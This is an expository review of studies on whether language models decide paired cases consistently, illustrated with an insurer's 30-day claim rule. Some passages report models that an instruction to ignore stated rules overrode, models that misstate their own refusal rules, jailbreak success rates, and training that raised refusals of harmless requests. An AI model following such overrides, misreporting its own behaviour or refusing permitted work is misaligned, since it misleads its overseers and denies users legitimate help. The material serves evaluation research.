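When the rule is written down and only an irrelevant detail changes, agreement is much higher. Chun and Elkins wrote nine cases with a clear answer under stated rules, three each about mortgage applications, university grade appeals and emergency department patients. One version of each case included an emotional story, and another included neutral text of about the same length. They tested eight models, running each prompt 20 times. The decisions differed in only 194 of 6,734 matched pairs, or 2.9%.

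The emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from −1.7 to +1.4. Of the decisions that changed, 45% became more favourable to the applicant and 55% less. Chun and Elkins take this balance as a sign of random variation. That is plausible because the temperature was 0.7, but comparing repeated runs of the neutral version would test it more directly.

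The models were worse at changing a decision when they should. When Chun and Elkins altered a decisive fact, such as the applicant's credit score, 82.2% of the decisions were right. Most of the failures came from two grade appeals that depended on a student's documents, where 44.1% and 55.3% of the decisions were right. In the financial and medical cases, at least 97% were right.

When Chun and Elkins removed the instruction to ignore the stories, the effect stayed close to zero, so the models were not just following that instruction. In another experiment, they deleted the clauses that made such stories inadmissible and placed the applicant's statement among the facts of the case. Approval rose by 2.4 points, with a range that still included zero. They kept the clauses that decide the case, such as the minimum credit score, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would behave without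 a rule. The models' decisions could be changed, since a one-line instruction to approve regardless of the rules worked on seven of the eight.

One result looks wrong. In a small follow-up with more persuasive stories, 43.2% of decisions reportedly changed, about fifteen times the share in the main experiment, yet the approval rate rose by only 0.6 points. A matching error could produce this. Three of the nine cases call for a favourable decision and six for an unfavourable one, so pairing a perfect model's decisions at random across cases would make 44% of the pairs differ (2 × 1/3 × 2/3). The average shift would still be correct, because it doesn't depend on which decisions are paired.

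### Names, credentials and framing

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, covered more kinds of detail and more kinds of decision. Their 3,000 cases came from ten fields, including hiring, lending and insurance claims. Each case had a second version with a different name or ethnic background, a different source for some of the information, or a different framing of the same fact, such as "95% survived" and "5% died". They tested 11 models on about 100 cases for each kind of change. These are the shares of decisions that changed for five of the models:

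| Model | Overall | Source | Framing | Name or background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1.1% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 10.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.7% | 8.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

On average across the 11 models, changing the source altered 5.8% of decisions, changing the framing altered 5.0%, and changing the name or background altered 2.2%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that researchers have paid too much attention to demographic bias and too little to source and framing.

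The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The baseline was 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, and about 5% of those decisions changed. In the main test, 140 of roughly 3,260 decisions changed, or 4.3%, so the edits meant to expose bias changed decisions no more often overall than the control edits did. Only Qwen3-32B has an overall rate clearly above 5%, with a Wilson interval from about 5% to 11%. Three of the steadiest models changed fewer than 1.5% of their decisions after a change of name, source or framing. Their random variation can hardly be as high as 5%, so each model needs its own baseline.

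Most of the clear evidence comes from investment decisions, where changing the source altered 22.6% of the recommendations and changing the framing altered 20.4%. Together, these account for about a third of all the changed decisions. But a recommendation that changes with the source isn't necessarily an error, because the source of financial advice may be relevant. In one example, the advice comes from a leading analyst at JP Morgan in one version and from an amateur investor's blog in the other. A careful person might trust the same figures more from the analyst.

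Basu and Chakraborty also tried to show that the changes weren't random. A second language model compared the reasons given in the two versions and found that the reasons didn't imply each other in 80% of the changed decisions. They call these changes "reasoned". However, a model that changes its decision at random will usually still write a reason that fits its decision, so different reasons don't rule out chance.

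One remedy was more successful. The model filled in a form with the facts of the case instead of making the decision, and an ordinary computer program then applied fixed rules to the form. For Kimi-K2.5, the share of changed decisions fell from 5.5% to zero in 473 cases. Seven of nine models improved, but GPT-5.2's share rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it filled in the form inconsistently. Decisions about university admissions also became less stable. A new framing hardly changed them when the models decided directly, but it changed 16.3% of them when the models used the form. An insurer could have a program apply the 30-day rule, but the model would still have to read the date of discovery from the claim.

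### Different wordings

The largest effects of wording come from a study of factual and mathematical questions rather than decisions. *Same Question, Different Answers* gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question, with random sampling switched off. It counted a conflict when a model's answers to one question didn't all fall in the same category, such as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The highest conflict rate was 47.6%, for a very small model on school mathematics. GPT-4.1's rates ranged from 7.7% on competition mathematics to 29.7% on obscure facts.

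| Model | Obscure facts: accuracy | Obscure facts: conflicts | School maths: accuracy | School maths: conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 29.7% | 94.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.2% | 35.5% | 94.2% | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.9% | 4.2% | 84.9% | 28.5% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.0% | 8.2% | 62.7% | 47.6% |

On school mathematics, the more accurate models in the table are also more consistent, but on obscure facts the order is almost reversed. Llama-3.1 8B appears extremely consistent on obscure facts, but this may be largely because it rarely answers: on a subset of the questions, it declined 95.3% of the time. Qwen-3 0.6B got none of the original questions right, so its answers could conflict only if it switched between giving a wrong answer and giving none.

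Human annotators checked about 1,250 of the paraphrases and agreed that 92% to 98% of them, depending on the set of questions, kept exactly the same meaning. Because each question had several paraphrases, the few that changed the meaning could still account for some of the conflicts. But they can't explain why the larger models did much better on the same mathematics problems.

### Past decisions in the prompt

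Experiments by Yao and colleagues suggest that showing a model an insurer's earlier decisions would make new ones more consistent only if the records are right. In one of their cases, a customer asks for a refund on a computer game after an update removed a feature that the shop had advertised. The customer bought the game 9 days ago, within the 14-day limit, but has played it for 3 hours, and the guarantee covers only games played for less than 2 hours. Other requests go to a discretionary review. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in none of six attempts when shown three similar requests marked as denied, but in all six when the researchers marked the same three as approved.

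The recorded decisions also affected models other than DeepSeek. Switching them raised GPT-5.6 Luna's approval rate by 32.7 points on requests under the policies of nine real companies and agencies, and Claude Haiku 5.5's by 30.9 points on requests under invented policies. All these requests were close calls for DeepSeek, and the past cases were near-copies of them. When the past cases were copied from a different request, the effect was 11.5 points on close calls and only 4.0 points on other requests, which were mostly ones that DeepSeek had always approved or always denied during selection.

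Yao and colleagues used three human annotators to check whether the opposite pull from the facts of past cases was a sensible correction that mainly stopped the model from approving requests that didn't deserve it. Past cases that deserved approval lowered the model's approval rate by 24.6 points on requests the annotators would approve and by 23.3 points on those they would deny. So the pull also moves the model away from decisions that people consider right.

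Correctly decided examples may still help. On cases that needed one simple calculation, three such examples raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 79.9% to 93.8%, while wrongly decided examples raised it only to 81.2%. The test used only 24 cases, so the difference between correct and incorrect examples could be due to chance.

Yao and colleagues also tested a safeguard against wrong records, in which a model first decides each stored case afresh and its decision replaces the recorded one. They reversed a quarter of the stored decisions, choosing the cases most likely to come up in a search. This shifted DeepSeek's new decisions toward the errors by 40.2 points without the safeguard and by 4.9 to 9.8 points with it. The safeguard missed the target they had set in advance on a stricter measure, which also counted the effect of the checking model's own mistakes.

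### How people compare

Chun and Elkins describe the effect of emotional stories on language models as about a hundred times smaller than in people. They use Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two percentages. The models' h was 0.003, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 50.15%. For people, they cite a range of 0.3 to 0.8, based mainly on reviews of earlier experiments. An h of 0.3 is equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 65%. The closest comparison is a review of 48 studies of jurors told to disregard inadmissible evidence, which found effects of about 0.30 to 0.45.

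No people judged the nine cases, however, and most of the cases are much easier than a juror's task. Jurors have to weigh conflicting testimony, while a loan officer only has to see that 672 is less than 680. A loan officer might ignore the emotional story as reliably as a language model does. Chun and Elkins acknowledge that the comparison is indirect and say the most important next step is to study people on the same cases.

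The human experiments most similar to a paired-case test are about moral judgment. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of related moral cases in different orders. Some pairs contrasted harming a person as a means to an end with harming someone as a side effect. The order influenced the judgments of all three groups to a similar degree and affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, the effects persisted among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue. Participants saw both cases in one sitting, so the task was more like judging two claims in one conversation than judging them a week apart.

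People also don't always give the same answer twice. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 70 people on short reasoning questions and later repeated the ones they had got wrong. In one, Ali is facing Chicago and turns right, and the participant has to say where Chicago is now. People's first and second answers were only moderately consistent, and consistency varied with the type of question. Because the retest left out questions that people had first answered correctly, it counted corrected slips as inconsistency but missed answers that would have been right both times. The result therefore can't be compared with a retest of a whole set, as in PRISM.

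The NeurIPS experiments give a clearer figure, with different groups of people agreeing on about three quarters of the papers, but this measures agreement between groups rather than the consistency of one person's decisions. No one can say whether claims handlers or a model are more consistent until both have judged the same pairs.

### Why the results differ

Expressed as the share of two decisions or answers that agree, the main results look like this:

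| Study | What changed | Deciding rule | Pairs that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chun and Elkins | an emotional story | stated | 97% |
| Basu and Chakraborty | name, source or framing | left to the model | 92% to 99% |
| Nokhiz and colleagues | the argument | implied by the question | 82% |
| *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* | the whole story | left to the model | about 81% to 87% |

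The last row is an approximate conversion from groups of five, and the row above it counts pairs without a logical contradiction. The studies with high agreement used written rules, but they also made small changes to the cases, while PRISM replaced the whole story. The table therefore can't establish whether written rules make models consistent. No study in it gives a model a written rule and then changes nearly everything else, as the bicycle and cellar pair does.

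Comparisons within a single study are safer, and they offer some support for the idea that exact criteria reduce the influence of emotional stories. Chun and Elkins tried three extra cases with vague criteria. In a university case that depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", the emotional story raised approval by 8.2 points, but the uncertainty range (−1.5 to 17.9) includes zero, so this is weak evidence. With unusual but exact limits, such as a minimum credit score of 723, the stories had no effect on any of the three models tested, and every decision was correct. Exact limits seem to help even when a model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

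Stronger models are often more consistent, but not always. On school mathematics, the share of questions with conflicting answers fell from 47.6% for the smallest Qwen-3 model to 16.5% for the largest. In Chun and Elkins's additional immigration cases, emotional stories raised approval by 6.1 points for the small Llama-3-8B and by 0.8 points on average. But in Basu and Chakraborty's test, GPT-5.2 changed 3.7% of its decisions, while the smaller GPT-OSS-120B changed 1.3%. The reasoning versions of Phi 4 also had less regular cut-offs than the ordinary version. Most of these studies used small or inexpensive models, and none tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

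The choice of score can affect the result as much as the choice of model. The same results from Nokhiz and colleagues give a contradiction rate of 78% for the worst story and 18% across all stories. Scores also fall when every answer in a group must be right, as with the question families in *Humanity's First Exam*.

The agreement rate also depends on how many of the cases are close calls. Suppose a model decides the two cases in a pair differently 2% of the time when the right decision is clear and 40% of the time when it is a close call. Its agreement rate is 94% if one pair in ten is a close call and 79% if half of them are. PRISM deliberately sets values against each other, while most of Chun and Elkins's cases depend on one or two numbers. Some of the gap between their results would therefore probably remain even if both had tested the same models with equally large changes to the cases.

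## What a high score shows about reasoning

Suppose an insurer tests a model on the 30-day rule and finds an agreement rate of 95%. This score is fairly good evidence that the model's decisions are predictable, weaker evidence that it applies the 30-day rule, and very weak evidence that it reasons well.

### Whether the decisions are predictable

An agreement rate is a kind of prediction score. Someone who knows the model's decision on the bicycle claim and predicts the same decision on the cellar claim will be right about 95% of the time, at least on pairs like those in the test.

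Predicting a model's decision on one claim by copying its decision on the partner claim can be less accurate than always guessing the more common decision. For the earlier model, with 88% agreement and a 10% accept rate, copying is right 88% of the time, but always predicting "decline" is right 90% of the time. If a model with the same agreement rate accepts half of all claims, always predicting the same decision is right only 50% of the time, so the partner's decision is informative.

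Real claims also don't come in pairs. To test how predictable the model is on them, the manager can write down the decision they expect on each claim in a new batch, run the model, and compare the number of correct predictions with the number they would get right by always guessing the same decision. The claims should come from the insurer's ordinary post, with its muddled dates and attached letters. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent* (2025) warns that results on a fixed test set may give little idea of how a model behaves in use, and shows a model betting against its own stated belief, so a prediction based only on its stated beliefs would have been wrong.

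### A shared cue that imitates the rule

A predictable model may be following a different rule from the author's. Suppose that whenever the author writes a claim with a prompt report, the claimant adds "we rang as soon as we could", and that the late claims leave this out. It would be an easy slip to make. A model that accepts every claim with the phrase, declines every claim without it and ignores the dates would make these decisions:

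| Claim | Days from discovery to report | Phrase present? | 30-day rule | Model that follows the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen bicycle | 12 | yes | accept | accept |
| Flooded cellar | 12 | yes | accept | accept |
| Stolen bicycle, late report | 41 | no | decline | decline |
| Flooded cellar, phrase removed | 12 | no | accept | decline |
| Stolen bicycle, late report, phrase added | 41 | yes | decline | accept |

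If the test contains only claims like the first three, the model's agreement rate and accuracy are both 100%, and kappa is 1. The model also passes every opposite-decision pair, because the phrase is missing whenever the report is late. Repeating the test wouldn't expose the model's reliance on the phrase, since its decisions never vary. Only the last two claims separate the phrase from the date, and the model gets both wrong.

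Testing one suspected cue against the report date takes four versions of a claim, reported promptly or late and with or without the cue. Testing five cues this way would take 64 versions, so with many cues it's easier to assign each one at random, independently of the date.

### Fitting rules to past decisions

A computer can search a record of decisions for rules that would explain them, including rules a person might not think of. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* After a bail hearing, a magistrate either grants a personal bond, which releases the defendant without payment, or sets an amount that the defendant must pay or cover with a bond. The data contained 22,361 cases, with details such as the defendant's age, charge and earlier warrants.

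The researchers used decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions that end in a decision. For each magistrate, they did the following:

1. They found all the small trees that fitted the magistrate's decisions about as well as the best one.
2. They set aside the cases that every one of these trees got wrong, about 18% of the total.
3. They fitted a new tree, at most five questions deep, to the remaining cases.

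For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new tree matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions. Manchanda and colleagues conclude that most of the magistrates behave much like simple algorithms.

The second step makes this conclusion look stronger than it is, because removing the cases that no good tree can explain is almost certain to improve the fit. Before the removal, the best tree reached 85% for only four magistrates. For one magistrate, the figure rose from 66% to 92%. The researchers examined 100 of the removed cases by hand and traced them all to form errors or missing information. In one pair of family assault cases, the magistrate granted a personal bond in the milder case and refused it in the more violent one, but the data recorded only the type of charge. This justifies leaving such cases out of a study of how magistrates use age and criminal history. However, a magistrate who considers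 the violence of an assault is following a rule that the tree doesn't contain.

A good fit also doesn't identify the rule, because many rules fit any finite set of decisions. For one magistrate, 1,188 different trees fitted about equally well.

Both problems are smaller with a language model. The tester knows everything in the prompt, so a decision can't be explained by information the tester lacks. The tester can also write new cases on which the fitted trees disagree. If half of the 1,188 trees accept a case and half decline it, the model's decision eliminates half of them. If the model's decisions don't vary between runs and one of the trees is right, as few as 11 such cases could leave a single tree.

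The magistrates also show that a decision-maker can be fairly consistent without applying the same rule as others. Manchanda and colleagues report that a magistrate made the same decision in similar cases 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. The researchers treat 50% as random guessing, but magistrates refused personal bonds in 82.5% of the original cases, and random decisions with that refusal rate would agree about 71% of the time. The gap between 76% and 55% is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

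The researchers also looked for conditions under which two magistrates' fitted trees disagreed. For one pair, the trees gave different decisions in 94% of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger. An insurer could similarly fit a tree to its model's decisions and compare it with the 30-day rule. If most disagreements involved claims above £10,000, the tester could examine those claims next.

### Comparing decisions with the model's stated rule

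Asking the model how it decides is quicker than testing it on paired cases. If it answers that it accepts claims for losses reported within 30 days of discovery, someone can use that rule to predict its decisions. The prediction may be wrong, though, because models often describe their own behaviour inaccurately. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stated that it would not respond to requests that invoke discrimination, but then wrote an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers when a user asked for one.

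That example comes from *Self-CTRL*, in which Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained the model to bring its stated rules and its behaviour closer together. Each training step starts with a user request, such as a question about the model's identity or emotions. The model responds to the request in one conversation and describes how it handles requests of that kind in another. Neither conversation includes the other's output. A jury of language-model judges, each assigned a different ethical theory, then scores how well the response fits the description.

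Researchers could use this score to reward a model for descriptions that fit its existing behaviour ("explanation training"), for responses that fit its description ("behaviour training"), or for both.

The best-known result comes from explanation training. A separate model, Gemini, served as the auditor. It read each rule the model stated and wrote one request that the model should refuse under that rule and one that it should answer. Training raised the share of requests the model refused, among those its own rule required it to refuse, from 36% to 92%. After training, the model still answered 99% of the requests its rule allowed.

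Explanation training changes the model's stated rule to fit its behaviour, so a model that helps with harmful requests can score well by saying that it does. A higher score after this training therefore doesn't show that the model made better decisions. Gemini also wrote new requests for each rule, so the requests differed before and after training. If training led the model to state narrower rules, Gemini may have written more extreme requests, which the model would have refused even before training.

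A second measure avoids this problem by using the same 400 borderline requests each time. Gemini predicted the model's response to each request with and without seeing the stated rule, and Pres and colleagues calculated how much the rule helped:

gain = (accuracy with the rule − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

The gain rose from −0.09 with the original rules to 0.81 with the trained ones. For example, if Gemini were right 70% of the time without a rule, the original rules would lower its accuracy to 67% and the trained ones would raise it to 94%. This increase in gain is good evidence that the trained rules helped predict ordinary borderline decisions. The researchers did not test the trained rules on requests designed to trick the model, and they expect the method to miss rare behaviour.

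Vague rules are another difficulty. In early attempts, the model often ended up giving "be safe" as its rule for every situation, which may be accurate but doesn't help anyone predict a decision. The final method asks the model to state what it will refuse, what it will provide and under what conditions. Training also needs both requests the model refuses and requests it answers. A second model, Qwen3-8B, refused so little that a vague rule could fit its responses as well as a precise one.

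An insurer can use the same idea without any training. It asks the model for its rule, gives the answer to someone who hasn't seen the model's decisions, and has that person predict the decisions on new claims. If the stated rule is the correct 30-day rule and the predictions are right, including on claims where the phrase and the date conflict, the insurer has much better evidence that the model applies the rule than an agreement rate provides. If the stated rule is instead to count from the event, accurate predictions would confirm that the model is applying the wrong rule.

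### Whether the model reasons well

Applying a deadline correctly takes little reasoning, and some systems that reason poorly are very consistent. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) cites an experiment by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods at various prices. The researchers checked whether a stable set of preferences could explain all its purchases. GPT-3.5's average score was above 0.997 out of 1, higher than people achieve in similar experiments, but few would conclude that it reasoned better than people. Andrews notes that the tests used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and that richer choices would be more demanding.

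Jiang and Zhai argue that a test of reasoning should specify a competence, a family of related problems that require it, and what counts as a correct answer. Failure on an elementary problem in the family is evidence that the model lacks the competence. Success is harder to interpret, since a model that judges every bicycle and cellar claim correctly has shown that it can apply a deadline, but not that it can weigh conflicting testimony about when a pipe burst.

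A direct approach is to measure consistency and reasoning separately and check whether they correlate. Oesterheld tried this with philosophy, where reference answers are especially scarce, using the dataset described in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025). It contains short texts that defend a position and critiques of those texts. Raters judged how good each critique was, without having to decide which positions were true.

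In one text, a moral conclusion supposedly follows from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A weak critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what she believes. A strong critique is that the second premise has moral content, because it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The human raters gave the weak critique an overall score of 0 to 0.05 and the strong one 0.95 to 1. Claude Opus 4 made one of its largest errors on the weak critique, judging that it effectively refuted the argument.

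A model's error score depends on how it ranks critiques of the same text. Each pair it puts in the wrong order adds the difference between the two human ratings to a total, which is then divided by the number of pairs. If the raters gave three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model swaps the last two, its error is 0.4/3, or about 0.13.

Oesterheld compared this error with inconsistency, which he measured by how differently a model scored reworded versions of the same critique. A positive correlation means that less consistent models, or prompts, also made more errors:

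| What he compared | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 32 models | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| The same, with one outlier kept | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 116 prompt and temperature settings, GPT-5 Nano | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 105 prompt and temperature settings, Claude Haiku 3 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The outlier, a small Qwen model, was about ten times as inconsistent as the next most inconsistent model. Including it halves the ordinary correlation but hardly affects the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. The relationship is still loose, since GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent. Generally capable models may also be both more consistent and better at philosophy, without either quality causing the other.

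Comparing different prompts for one model avoids much of that problem, and Oesterheld considers those results more important. Such comparisons also resemble a crude form of training, in which a developer tries many prompts and keeps the most consistent one. With a correlation of 0.24, this would not be very effective. If both measures follow a bell curve, the more consistent of two prompts would be the better judge about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The true relationship could be stronger, since the margins of error were so wide that they overlapped for nearly all the GPT-5 Nano settings. The results for Claude Haiku 3 are compatible with no relationship, and Oesterheld couldn't collect more data because the model's developer had retired it.

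The error score is an imperfect measure of reasoning. In the 2025 version of the dataset, one person, Emery Cooper, had rated 946 of the 951 critiques. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote are almost always strong, while long critiques written by models are disproportionately weak. A model could therefore score well by recognizing the style of a critique, much as the insurance model recognized a phrase.

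Oesterheld described these experiments as preliminary and planned a fuller paper. In August 2026, his team announced a set of benchmarks that measure consistency and judgment separately. Their index, described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), combines scores for judging critiques (60%), consistency (20%) and reasoning about decision theory (20%). The consistency part checks, for example, that a model never considers "A and B" more likely than A alone. Cooper and colleagues treat frequent inconsistency as a sign of poor reasoning, but a perfectly consistent model would score only 20 out of 100 on their index if it did no better than random guessing on the other two parts.

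### Consistent models that repeat their mistakes

In one medical test, the more consistent models made more mistakes. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether ten models agreed with their own output when they evaluated it. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer. It then answers the rewritten question and counts as consistent if it chooses that option.

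Mancoridis and Hitzig compared these scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. After adjusting for accuracy on a medical exam, they found that more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. According to their equation, if a model repeats 40% of the mistakes, one with a consistency score 0.1 higher would repeat about 43%.

This comparison covers only ten models, though, and it can't show that consistency causes mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a medical topic did not predict mistakes on that topic. The relationship also became much weaker when the researchers left out one test, in which a model gives a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then evaluates it. Many of the medical mistakes were omissions, such as a missing safety warning, so a model that approves incomplete explanations might do badly for that reason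 rather than because it is consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig also acknowledge that they could not fully separate consistency from a general tendency to answer "yes".

Even so, the study identifies a risk for an insurer that asks a model to check its own work. A model that counted from the event when it declined the bicycle claim will probably do the same when it reviews the decision, and so confirm the error. The review is useful only if the model sometimes reasons differently the second time, or if a different reviewer does the review.

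### Consistency as a training target

If consistency correlated with good reasoning, developers could reward models for consistency without knowing the right answers. Oesterheld finds this attractive because people who disagree about whether insects are conscious can still agree that two wordings of the question deserve the same answer. A computer can also generate many such wordings and check whether the answers match.

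Andrews gives the idea a mathematical basis. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that a claim is genuine and a 60% probability that it isn't. Someone could sell the model a 50p bet on each outcome at the model's own odds, collect 30p for each, and pay out 50p whichever outcome occurs. The seller makes a certain profit of 10p for every pound of bets. Statisticians call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. A developer can use the largest certain profit per pound as a training penalty:

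penalty = the highest profit, per pound of bets, that a bettor can guarantee whatever happens

A theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti implies that the penalty is zero if and only if the probabilities are consistent with the laws of probability. A model with a penalty of zero therefore can't fail any other test of coherence on the same answers. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a limit on such losses as both a definition of understanding and a training objective.

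The penalty can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. A model that gives a genuine claim a 90% probability of being genuine and a 10% probability of being false has a penalty of zero, but so does a model that reverses the two figures. Andrews acknowledges that "coherence is not enough". A model can also make coherent choices in pursuit of a bad goal. He therefore recommends using the penalty as a measurement and as an addition to other training signals, not as the only objective.

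Rewarding matching decisions has a similar weakness. Suppose a model is right with probability a on each claim in a same-decision pair, independently. Then:

expected agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

The slope of this expression is 4a − 2. It is positive when a is above 0.5 and negative when a is below it, so the reward pushes the model towards whichever decision it already favours. For example, suppose the model is right 70% of the time on theft claims, which make up 70% of the total, and 40% of the time on flood claims, which make up the rest. If each pair contains two claims of the same type and training affects the two types separately, complete success would produce these results:

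| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on thefts | 70% | 100% |
| Accuracy on floods | 40% | 0% |
| Overall accuracy | 61% | 70% |
| Agreement | 56% | 100% |

Overall accuracy improves, but every flood victim now gets the wrong decision. Pairing thefts with floods would make the model treat them the same, but it could then get both right or both wrong. A model that accepts everything would also earn the full reward.

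A model that claims to refuse every request and does so is perfectly consistent, so Pres and colleagues added a reward for engaging with requests and continued ordinary instruction training alongside. With these changes, behaviour training reduced successful attacks on a standard safety test from 15% to 0.5%. The refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%, which the researchers consider a small shift, though it might matter in customer service. Training only on a judge's assessment of the responses, without a stated rule, worked slightly better in the test with Gemini's requests, so it isn't clear how much the consistency requirement contributed.

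An older line of research shows how easily a consistency objective can settle on the wrong feature. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, a method for finding what a model knows by examining its internal activity. The researchers gave a model both "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate from the model's activity the probability that each version was true. Writing p for the first probability and q for the second, they minimized:

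[p − (1 − q)]² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one, and the second penalizes a probe that gives both versions a probability of one half. The researchers expected that few features of a model's activity other than truth would satisfy these conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can make both terms zero. Take a feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question contains the letter z. A probe that sets p = h and q = 1 − h makes the first term zero, and the second term is also zero because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a feature, because what training finds also depends on which features are most prominent in the model's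 activity.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, where the probe should have learned to tell whether a review was positive. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), while many probes identified the added word every time. In another experiment, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

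In a post about this work, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues gave a probability of over 95% that contrast-consistent search would not directly help with aligning AI systems. They put that probability at 70% for other consistency-based methods that don't use labels.

Newer methods still have this problem. In *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested several on more realistic material, including maths solutions that either did or didn't agree with the user. Accuracy fell when a feature like this agreement was prominent, and combining several probes helped only sometimes. One method has a model label examples, then relabel them using the first labels as a guide. On political statements, it treated all the liberal answers as correct.

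Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed because people use these methods where they have no right answers to check against. An insurer can create those answers by having people decide a few hundred claims under the handbook. It can then leave those claims out of training and check whether accuracy on them rises along with agreement.
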